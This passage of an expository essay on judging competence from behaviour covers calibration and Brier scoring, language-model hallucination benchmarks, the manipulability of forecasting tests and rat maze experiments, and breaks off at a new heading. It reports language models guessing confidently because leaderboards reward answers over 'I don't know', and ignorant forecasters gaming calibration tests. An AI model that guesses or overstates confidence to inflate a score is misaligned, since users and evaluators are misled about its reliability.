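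Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend inference from behaviour, though their subject is consciousness. They would attribute consciousness to a system when doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They accept that finding in a machine the same computations that make people conscious could be enough to justify the attribution, but deny that it is necessary. Nobody agrees on what those computations are, and large language models are too complicated for anyone to identify them from the weights. Scientists also learned what they know about such processes in people largely from how people behave.

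They dismiss Block's machine as physically impossible, and overstate the case by adding that it would take forever to find its replies. A machine that stores its conversations as a branching tree only has to follow one branch, so the number of steps depends on the length of the conversation, not the size of the table. The delay comes from the distance signals have to travel, which Shieber already takes into account in his 27-second figure.

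Palminteri and Wu use Bayes's theorem to state their principle, so how confident we should be that a system is conscious also depends on how probable that seemed before we observed its behaviour. They put that probability at 1 for other people, very high for apes and much lower for language models, which are physically very unlike us. If a person and a machine behaved identically, we could therefore still be more confident that the person was conscious. They also let knowledge of a system's design affect the starting probability. In practice this narrows their disagreement with Konigsberg, since both use knowledge that doesn't come from behaviour.

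Palminteri and Wu's case about consciousness doesn't carry over to competence unchanged. An agent that would give correct answers throughout the stated range is competent, whatever goes on inside it. Consciousness is a hidden state that might explain an answer, and no set of answers amounts to having it. Palminteri and Wu acknowledge that this makes mimicry a serious problem, because language models trained on human text learn to produce the remarks that conscious people make. A model might well say it is in pain whether or not it felt anything, so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence of pain.

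## The same answers held with different confidence

Suppose three agents take a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and give identical answers, 80 of them right. Each agent also states how likely each of its answers is to be right. Agent A states 95 percent for 60 answers, 57 of which are right, and 57.5 percent for the other 40, 23 of which are right. Agent B states 80 percent for every answer, and Agent C states 99 percent. An examiner who marks only the answers gives all three a score of 80.

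A and B are both perfectly calibrated, since 57 out of 60 is 95 percent, 23 out of 40 is 57.5 percent and 80 out of 100 is 80 percent. C is overconfident. A is still much more useful than B, because A's user can see which 40 answers are doubtful and check them, while B's user knows only that about 20 answers are wrong, not which ones.

### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both calibration and this ability to pick out the doubtful answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A perfect score is 0. B scores 0.2² = 0.04 on each right answer and 0.8² = 0.64 on each wrong one, which gives an average of (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64)/100 = 0.16.

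*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that the score is "strictly proper", which means agents can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the agent states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p. If A had stated 95 percent on its doubtful answers, its average score on them would have been 0.385 instead of 0.244.

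Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability and resolution, we group the answers by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of right answers in it. Lower is better, and a calibrated agent scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Both averages are weighted by the number of answers in each group. Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three agents, because they gave the same answers.

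A's resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.575 − 0.80)², or about 0.034. B and C each put all their answers in one group, so their resolution is 0. C's reliability is (0.99 − 0.80)², or about 0.036.

| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.126 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.036 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.196 |

C's score is worse than the uncertainty term alone, so a user who knew that C is right 80 percent of the time would do better to assign 80 percent to every answer than to use C's stated probabilities.

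C's confidence is easy to correct once someone has marked the test. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes grouping answers by their stated probability and replacing that probability with the share of the group that was right. This changes C's 99 percent to 80 percent, which makes C identical to B. The same method cannot turn B into A, because B never sorted its answers into groups. Foster and Hart regard this sorting as the mark of expertise. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100 and 0 percent, and another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score over calibration alone for testing experts, partly because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good calibration by choosing forecasts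 strategically.

Resolution can't replace the Brier score either. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure whether the higher probabilities go to the right answers or the wrong ones. An agent that stated 0 percent for its 80 right answers and 100 percent for its 20 wrong ones would have the highest possible resolution, 0.16, and the worst possible Brier score, 1. A user who knew to reverse its probabilities could tell exactly which answers were right.

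A is unlikely to have sorted its answers this well by luck. If it had picked the 60 high-confidence answers at random, they would have included about 12 of the 20 wrong ones on average. The chance that they would include three or fewer is about 1 in 165,000.

### Declining to answer

Suppose each agent now declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 70 percent:

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Declined |
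|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 0 |

A avoids 17 errors but also gives up 23 right answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a test should state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An agent can then expect to gain by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. If our three agents follow their own stated confidence, they score as follows:

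| Threshold t | Points lost per error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 0 | −100 |

At a threshold of 0.9, B declines every question, which is prudent but unhelpful, and C answers every question and scores very badly. The top row shows ordinary marking, where the quality of an agent's confidence doesn't affect its score. An agent like A that declined its 40 doubtful questions would score only 57 under ordinary marking, so the examiner would rank it below C.

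Suppose the next test is harder, with only 20 questions of the kind A answers with 95 percent confidence and 80 of the kind it answers with 57.5 percent confidence. If accuracy on each kind stays the same, all three agents get 19 + 46 = 65 right. A's average confidence drops from 80 to 65 percent, and the user can see this warning sign before anyone marks the test. B still states 80 percent and C still states 99. If the agents decline to answer when their confidence is below 70 percent, A makes one error and leaves 80 questions unanswered, while B and C each make 35 errors.

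B was calibrated on the first test only because 80 percent was the right average for that mix of questions. On the harder test, B is overconfident and has a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.205 for A. A is still perfectly calibrated because it can tell the two kinds of question apart, and only their mix has changed.

### People with the same accuracy

Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. One measure is how often the person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A scores 78 percent, while B and C score 50 percent, which is no better than chance. Sensitivity is separate from calibration, since A would still score 78 percent if it stated confidences of 99 and 98 percent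 instead of 95 and 57.5.

People who are better at a task also tend to get higher estimates of metacognitive sensitivity, as *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* notes, so psychologists need a measure that adjusts for task performance. In signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well someone distinguishes two alternatives, such as whether the left or the right circle contains more dots. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with ideal insight into their own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives 1 for ideal insight and less than 1 for someone whose confidence ratings are less informative than their d′ would allow.

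*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) used this ratio to compare patients with damage near the front of the brain, patients with temporal lobe damage and healthy people. Participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The difference between the circles shrank by one dot after two right answers in a row and grew by one after each error, which kept everyone's accuracy at about the same level. In a separate memory task, participants picked out the word they had seen on an earlier list.

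| Group | Right answers (dots) | Mean confidence (dots) | Meta-d′/d′ (dots) | Meta-d′/d′ (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal damage (7 people) | 65.9% | 3.91 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage (11) | 65.6% | 3.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy (19) | 64.6% | 4.15 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or average confidence, but the frontal patients were much less able to tell which of their answers about the dots were right. A ratio of 0.46 means roughly that, although they got 66 percent right, their confidence was only as informative as that of an ideal judge of their own answers who got 57 percent right.

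The study included only seven frontal patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They differed clearly from the healthy group (p = 0.001), but their difference from the temporal lobe patients was borderline (p = 0.059 and 0.044 on two tests). *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure* reports that healthy volunteers also differ substantially in metacognitive ability on a task about moving dots, again with accuracy held constant.

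The frontal patients' insight into their memory was close to ideal, so a tester who measured only that would have misjudged their insight on the dot task. Insight seems to carry over between more similar tasks. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011) found in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* that people with better insight on one visual task tended to have better insight on another, even though their accuracy on the two tasks was not correlated in the same way.

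### Language models with similar accuracy

Two of OpenAI's language models had nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but behaved very differently when they didn't get the answer right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, gives the figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
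| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. But of the answers each model actually gave, 46 percent of gpt-5-thinking-mini's were right, compared with 24 percent of o4-mini's.

OpenAI blames this kind of leaderboard for encouraging models to guess. A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that answers "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, declining to answer is never the best response, however unsure the agent is. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give partial credit.

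Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in spring 2026, 57 percent, but a net score of only 20, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55 percent and a net score of 33. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37 percent of the questions wrongly, and Gemini about 22 percent.

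On the revised test from October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy, at 79 percent, and net score, at 67. It also reports each model's hallucination rate. Of the questions the model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly, rather than partly or not at all. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4 percent. The rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0.

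The net score also depends on the penalty for errors. A wrong answer loses one point, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. If A declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 70 percent, its net score would be 54, compared with 60 for B and C, even though A's confidence is far more informative. A low net score can therefore come from a threshold that doesn't suit the scoring, as well as from poor judgement about which answers are right.

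Researchers can measure confidence more finely by asking a model to state it as a number or by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly overstate their confidence when asked for it. The overview also reports that training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less calibrated, possibly because such training tends to favour confident responses.

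*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the confidence of four small models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the probabilities they gave to the words of their answers. On the measure that gives A 78 percent, the models ranged from 76 to 85 percent. Google's Gemma-2 got 62.7 percent of all the questions right, and Meta's Llama-3-Instruct got 58.4 percent. But when each model was scored only on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, Gemma-2 got 80.1 percent right and Llama got 82.8 percent. A user who could hand half of the questions to someone else might therefore do better with the model that was less accurate overall.

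That gap is small, and it depends on how well the answers were marked. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Much of this came from an automatic marker that often missed correct answers inside longer sentences. For one model, it missed 53 percent of the answers that human markers accepted. Cacioli withdrew the claim after correcting the marking, and warns that the remaining marking errors affect some models more than others.

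### Stated confidence is also an output

A, B and C are observationally equivalent only under a test that records nothing but their answers. A stated probability is an output too, and asking for probabilities separates them, just as the raw readings separated the three thermometers when the room temperature drifted.

The larger record is still finite, so another agent could match all of A's answers and probabilities on the 100 questions and differ on the next one. A's confidence may also be unreliable on new kinds of questions. Suppose a third test has 100 trick questions that all look easy, and A states 95 percent for every answer but gets only 60 right. A's Brier score is then about 0.36 and B's is 0.28, so A does worse than an agent that can't tell easy questions from hard ones. The rule of declining below 70 percent catches none of the 40 errors. A threshold chosen on one topic can fail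 in the same way on another.

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports a related problem in real models. The researchers trained ten fairly small language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they had not trained on, though the researchers had also changed how they measured confidence.

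The trained confidence followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to those used in training. On less familiar questions, it followed the model's consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. For one model trained and tested on different kinds of arithmetic problem, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.99. When the same model was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Confidence also switched to following consistency when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine.

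Consistency is often a good guide to correctness, because a model that is competent in a subject usually settles on the right answer. It fails when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, and the trained model was highly confident on many medical questions where this happened. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect these errors itself, since it can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. A tester would need to ask a model some medical questions and mark the answers to find out whether its confidence on such questions can be trusted.

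## Passing a forecasting test without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost certain of passing a calibration test, whatever the weather turns out to be. Each evening the forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day, and the test compares these probabilities with the actual weather. Thermometer B, by contrast, passed its test only because the room stayed at 20 degrees.

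One easy test requires the average forecast over 100 days to come within one percentage point of the share of days on which it rained. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a method for passing tests of this kind. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The next forecast is 50 percent when the total is zero, 100 percent when it is below zero, and 0 percent when it is above zero.

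After the first day the total is either −0.5 or 0.5, and it always has one of those two values from then on. After 100 days the two averages therefore differ by exactly half a percentage point. The forecaster says 50 percent on the first evening and, every evening after that, predicts with certainty that tomorrow will be like today. This passes the test even if rainy and dry days alternate, in which case every forecast after the first is wrong.

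### The calibration test

This forecaster fails the calibration test because the test groups days by forecast. When rainy and dry days alternate, it never rains on the days when the forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain.

A forecaster who announces the true probabilities will pass, as Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). In the long run, it will rain on about 30 percent of the days for which this forecaster says 30 percent. The same is true if the tester checks any subset of days, such as Mondays or days that follow rain, as long as the tester chooses each day using only what people knew the day before.

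Dawid's theorem is about the forecaster's own probabilities. It implies that anyone whose daily forecasts follow the rules of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record is so far. A forecaster's confidence in their own calibration is therefore poor evidence of it. Dawid also considered forecasters who cheat by announcing probabilities they don't believe. He thought this might work to a limited extent, but wouldn't guarantee that the forecasts match the observed frequencies on every selection of days.

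A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't be sure of passing even the basic calibration test. Oakes (1985) showed this by imagining weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. In a simple version, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise, so among days given the same forecast, the frequency of rain differs from the forecast by at least 50 points. The fixed rule and this imaginary weather together produce a particular sequence of rainy and dry days. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but it could produce the same sequence by chance, and the rule would then fail the test.

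The solution is to randomise. Suppose on many evenings the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 45 and 55 percent. The weather can't depend on the coin, so it will rain about equally often after either forecast. If it rains about half the time, each forecast will be off by about five points. A complete method also has to move to other forecasts when it rains much more or less than half the time. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that such methods exist. A forecaster who uses one is almost certain to be well calibrated in the long run, for every possible sequence of weather.

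### Testing as a game against nature

Other forecasting tests share calibration's weakness. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and gives a forecaster who announces the true probabilities at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, shows that someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. Such a test is called manipulable.

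The proof treats testing as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

1. The forecaster chooses a theory, which specifies what to announce after every possible run of weather. An imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the sequence of rainy and dry days. The forecaster wins if the theory passes the test. Both players may choose at random.
2. Suppose the forecaster knows the probability with which nature will choose each sequence. The forecaster can announce forecasts based on those probabilities. They are then the true probabilities, so the forecaster has at least a 95 percent chance of passing.
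3. The minimax theorem states that, in games like this, a player can guarantee as much without knowing the opponent's probabilities as with knowing them. So there is a single randomised strategy that gives the forecaster at least a 95 percent chance against anything nature does.
4. One thing nature could do is choose a particular sequence with certainty. The strategy therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of passing on every sequence.

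Rock, paper, scissors illustrates the third step. You can at least break even on average if you know how often your opponent plays each move, and you can guarantee the same result without knowing anything about your opponent by choosing among the three moves at random, with equal probability. Sandroni needs Ky Fan's more general version of the minimax theorem because a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities.

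A two-day test is small enough to work out in full. The forecaster gives a probability for each of the four possible sequences, and fails if the one that occurs is the one the forecaster called least likely. (A fixed rule settles ties.) The least likely of four sequences has a probability of at most 25 percent, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes at least 75 percent of the time. An ignorant forecaster can pick one of these four theories at random:

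| Theory | Chance of rain on day 1 | Chance on day 2 after rain | Chance on day 2 after a dry day | Fails if the weather is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | Rain, rain |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | Rain, dry |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | Dry, rain |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | Dry, dry |

Each theory rules out one sequence and treats the other three as equally likely. Whatever the weather does, exactly one of the four theories fails, so the ignorant forecaster is guaranteed a 75 percent chance of passing, the same as the expert. In a ten-day version there are 1,024 sequences, and both are guaranteed a 1,023 in 1,024 chance.

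Sandroni's result assumes that the forecaster knows the test, but keeping the test secret may not help much. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that choosing secretly among several tests amounts to using one random test, which the forecaster can prepare for. To do so, the forecaster has to know how likely each test is to be chosen. Olszewski and Sandroni show that for any strategy, there is some test and some weather that make the forecaster almost certain to fail, even though the test gives a true expert at least an even chance of passing.

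### More checks and more data

Dawid doubted that cheats could match the weather on every selection of days. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, shows that they can do so for any countable list of selections, even an infinite one such as all the selections a computer program could make. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that, whatever the weather, the new errors tend to pull the accumulated errors back towards zero. The running-total method at the start of this section does the same for a single check. Lehrer's method also needs no coin tosses, because the checks select days by past weather and don't group them by forecast.

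Lehrer constructs the method, but no computer could carry it out for the list of all computable selections. Dawid was also right about the full, uncountable collection of selections. Foster and Vohra explain that forecasts that passed every one of those checks would have to agree with the true probabilities about the future too, whereas ordinary calibration only requires forecasts to fit the past.

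Olszewski and Sandroni consider tests with no fixed end, in which the tester can collect data for as long as needed and may reject a forecaster on any day, using only the weather and the forecasts up to that day. They prove that every such test is manipulable if it is unlikely to reject the true probabilities.

They also express the result as a contract. Suppose a client pays for a theory now and will fine the forecaster $100,000 if a test ever rejects it. If a true expert has at most a 1 percent chance of rejection, the expected fine is at most $1,000, so a fee of $1,000 is enough for the expert to accept. An ignorant forecaster can keep the chance of rejection barely above 1 percent however the weather turns out, so they will accept a fee slightly above $1,000. A larger fine doesn't help, since the client must raise the fee in proportion to keep the expert.

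*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to testers who see the entire infinite sequence of forecasts and weather before deciding. It covers all Borel tests, which include practically any rule someone could write down. The paper also proves that tests outside this class can resist manipulation, but the proof uses the axiom of choice, which can prove that something exists without showing how to construct it. In practice, then, a tester who assumes nothing about the weather and sees only daily forecasts can't solve the problem by waiting longer.

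### Tests that resist manipulation

One solution is to require the whole theory in advance, including forecasts for weather that may never occur. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) assigns each theory a set of weather sequences, and the theory passes only if the actual sequence is in its set. A true theory gives its set a probability of 1, so a true expert is certain to pass. For the theory that a fair coin decides the weather every day, the set could contain all infinite sequences in which it rains half the time in the long run.

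Any given wrong theory has any chance of passing only if the true process belongs to a "small" collection. An ignorant forecaster might still pass by choosing a theory at random, but Dekel and Feinberg prove that some tests of this kind prevent that too. Their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed such a test without this assumption (*A nonmanipulable test*, 2009).

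"Small" is a technical term from topology here, and does not mean improbable. The set of sequences in which it rains half the time in the long run is small in this sense, even though a fair coin deciding each day's rain would be certain to produce one of them. If we accept a slight chance of rejecting a true theory, the tester can reject wrong theories after finitely many days, but rejecting an ignorant forecaster may take extremely long, and there is no date by which a theory has passed. Many real forecasters also could not supply a complete theory, because they claim to know only tomorrow's chance of rain once they have seen today's weather.

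The tester can also assume something about the weather. Suppose both sides know that the daily chance of rain never changes, that each day is independent of the others, and that the chance is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. The forecaster must name one of these figures, and after 1,000 days the tester can be nearly certain which is right. Whatever random method an ignorant forecaster uses, at least one of the five figures has no more than a 20 percent chance of being named. That figure could be the right one, so the forecaster can't guarantee much more than a 20 percent chance of passing. With a hundred possible figures and enough data to tell them apart, the guarantee drops to about 1 percent.

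The proof fails here at its second step. If nature picks one of the five figures at random, the forecaster is not allowed to announce the combined process, because its forecasts would change from day to day as the weather revealed which figure nature had picked. In *Testable Forecasts*, Pomatto (2019) shows more generally that an assumption makes good testing possible exactly when some weighted average of the permitted processes is far enough from every one of them.

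But Olszewski and Sandroni note that a tester who knew enough about the weather to make an assumption like this could work out the correct figure from the data and wouldn't need a forecaster.

A weaker assumption, that the process is exchangeable, may not be enough to stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. A process is exchangeable if the order of rainy and dry days makes no difference to the probability of a sequence. It is as if nature drew one coin from a bag of differently biased coins and then tossed it every day. The expert claims to know what is in the bag. A random choice between bags is equivalent to one larger bag, so the second step of the proof works again. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test of such claims that ends after a fixed number of days and reliably passes an expert who does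 know. The paper also gives a test that prevents this, but it needs an infinite sequence of forecasts and outcomes. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a different assumption, that the forecaster must be able to learn from the data and eventually have learned enough to give sharp predictions of future frequencies. In its test, the forecaster has to name the date by which this will happen.

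A tester could instead accept that some true experts will fail. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test in which the tester starts with an opinion about which processes are likely, makes forecasts from it, and updates them as data arrive. A forecaster passes if their forecasts eventually assign the actual weather a higher probability than the tester's did, and if the two sets of forecasts don't become nearly the same too quickly. By the tester's own probabilities, an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail. A true expert fails only when the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities alone, which happens for a topologically small set of processes. Stewart considers it excessive to demand that a test pass the true expert on every process, and that seems right, because the tester loses little by turning away an expert whose forecasts they could soon have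 made themselves.

### Comparing forecasters

Comparing two forecasters can expose an ignorant one if the other knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra describe a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose that on 200 days one forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain and the other gives 70 percent. If the first is the expert, it will rain on about 60 of those days, not the 140 or so that the other's forecasts imply. An ignorant forecaster can't prepare for this without knowing what the expert will say.

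This does not help if nobody knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that several ignorant forecasters, working independently, can all produce forecasts that are likely to pass a comparative test, whatever the data turn out to be.

A forecaster who does know what a rival will say can exploit the comparison. Pomatto gives an example in which a challenger passes by assigning the actual sequence a higher probability than a benchmark forecaster did. Suppose the test lasts ten days and the benchmark gives all 1,024 sequences equal probability. The challenger picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and raises the probability of each of the others to 1 in 1,023. The challenger then beats the benchmark with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. (This test can also fail a true expert, since someone who agrees exactly with the benchmark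 doesn't beat it.)

The challenger wins by a tiny margin, because 1/1,023 is only about 0.1 percent more than 1/1,024. On the rare occasions when it loses, it loses as badly as possible, because it gave the actual weather a probability of zero. A tester can prevent this trick by taking the margin into account, for example by requiring the challenger's probability to be at least 20 times the benchmark's. If the benchmark is correct, no strategy can meet that requirement more than 5 percent of the time.

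Fund managers can do something similar. Foster and Vohra explain that some standard performance measures assume returns follow a normal or lognormal distribution. A manager can use derivatives to hide the risk of a rare but very large loss and look skilful for a long time.

### What an ordinary track record is worth

These theorems concern forecasters who know the test and choose their forecasts to pass it. They don't imply that forecasters usually pass tests without knowing anything. People who simply say what they think often fail. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's summary of a study of political and economic forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 percent probability to good outcomes that happened 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave a 70 percent probability to bad outcomes that happened 12 percent of the time. Dawid, by contrast, cites evidence that experienced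 weather forecasters are mostly well calibrated. That record is evidence that they know something about the weather, because few ignorant people would produce it unless they were deliberately trying to pass a calibration test.

The theorems also apply only to tests that a true expert would nearly always pass, and they guarantee only that an ignorant forecaster can pass too. They don't guarantee a good Brier score, which rewards informative forecasts as well as calibration. Someone who says 50 percent every day always scores 0.25, and nobody could expect to do better if a fair coin decided the weather. An ignorant forecaster therefore can't guarantee a score better than 0.25.

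Suppose a tester passes only forecasters who score below 0.10 over 1,000 days. The theorems don't apply to this test, because it fails a true expert when the weather is too unpredictable. That is acceptable to many users, who want forecasts that help them make decisions, and even a perfect expert can't provide those for coin tosses. The score still has to be compared with others, because in a desert anyone who forecasts a 0 percent chance of rain every day will score close to 0. If a forecaster does much better than both that simple rule and the other available forecasters, we have good evidence that their forecasts were informative over those 1,000 days. This doesn't tell us whether their forecasts would be informative in a different climate.

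Foster and Vohra explain why a good score can't serve as a test for every possible process. To judge whether 0.25 was the best achievable score, the tester has to know how predictable the weather was, but in this setting that is unknown. Scores are useful for comparing forecasters, but they don't show that any of them knows the true probabilities.

Even when a strategy for passing a test exists, it may be too hard for anyone to use. Sandroni and Shmaya note that the impossibility theorems prove that such strategies exist but don't give a practical way to construct them. Foster and Vohra describe a simple test, from work by Vohra and Lance Fortnow, that treats the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a list of its factors. A forecaster fails if the list is correct and they didn't consider it likely. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers quickly,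 which most experts believe no ordinary computer can do. Running the test takes very little computation, because multiplying the factors is enough to check them.

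## Animals and pupils who succeed by different means

Two rats may succeed at the same task by different means, even though rats don't choose their answers to suit a test, as an ignorant forecaster can. Suppose a rat always starts from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze, and the food is always at the end of the west arm. After some training, the rat runs to the centre, turns right and finds the food. It may have used the objects it can see around the maze to learn where the food is, or it may have learned only to turn right. Nobody can tell which by watching these runs, because a rat starting from the north arm would go west either way.

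### Going to a place or making a turn

This question divided American psychologists in the 1940s. Edward Tolman thought animals form something like a map of their surroundings. Followers of Clark Hull thought they link a stimulus, such as the sight of the junction, to a response, such as a right turn. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the experiments that followed. Tolman's group started rats from two opposite arms of a maze. For some rats the food stayed in one place, and for others it moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats whose food stayed in place learned much faster, and Tolman concluded that going to a place comes more naturally to them. This comparison shows which task is easier, but it doesn't show what a rat has learned when either kind of learning would work.

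In 1947, Hugh Blodgett and Kenneth McCutchan tested whether rats found food in a maze by using a landmark or by repeating a turn. They trained the rats from a single starting point in plain surroundings with one landmark, a shiny disc ten inches wide, just outside the maze. Then they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Rats that had used the disc to find the food should have gone to the opposite arm, but most rats made the same turn as before.

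Goodman points out a weakness in this test. Even a rat that followed the disc might not have had a map, because it could simply have learned to run towards the disc. Later experimenters therefore put many objects around the maze and left them where they were. They moved the rat instead, and started it from the opposite arm:

| Starting arm | Rat that goes to the place | Rat that turns right |
|---|---|---|
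| North (training) | West | West |
| South (probe) | West | East |

This test clearly identifies the rats that repeat a turn. It is less informative about the others, because a rat that runs towards one object near the west arm will also go west.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, combined this kind of probe with a way of temporarily switching off part of the brain. As Packard describes in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, the rats trained for seven days from the same starting arm and then had a probe trial from the opposite arm on day 8. They trained for another seven days and had a second probe on day 16. Before each probe, the experimenters injected either an inactive solution or the anaesthetic lidocaine into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus.

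| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive solution | Most go to the place | Most repeat the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | Place learning no longer shows | Most repeat the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Most go to the place | Most go to the place |

The first row shows that the untreated rats changed their method between the two probes. The correct arm stayed the same throughout training, so a record of correct choices would not have revealed the change. The last row shows that the rats still knew the place on day 16, even though they would normally have made the turn. When the experimenters silenced the caudate nucleus, the rats used this older knowledge again.

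A later experiment by Packard supports this explanation. Packard injected rats with glutamate, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to each other, after early training sessions. Rats injected in the hippocampus still mostly went to the place on day 16, while rats injected in the caudate nucleus were already mostly repeating the turn on day 8.

A probe trial therefore shows which kind of learning is guiding a rat at the time, but the rat may have learned more than that. *Place versus response learning revisited* reports experiments on a maze with arms like the spokes of a wheel. The experimenters rearranged the maze to test the two kinds of learning separately and found that well-trained rats had strongly learned both.

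A rat's choice also depends on the circumstances. According to Goodman, rats tend to go to the place when there are many objects around the maze and to repeat the turn when there are few. Stress, such as that caused by the smell of a predator, makes them more likely to repeat the turn. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that it was fruitless to ask whether rats are by nature place learners or turn learners, because they use whatever cues are relevant. Researchers would need further tests before extending a result from one probe to rats with more training or in a barer room.

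### Pressing a lever for food or from habit

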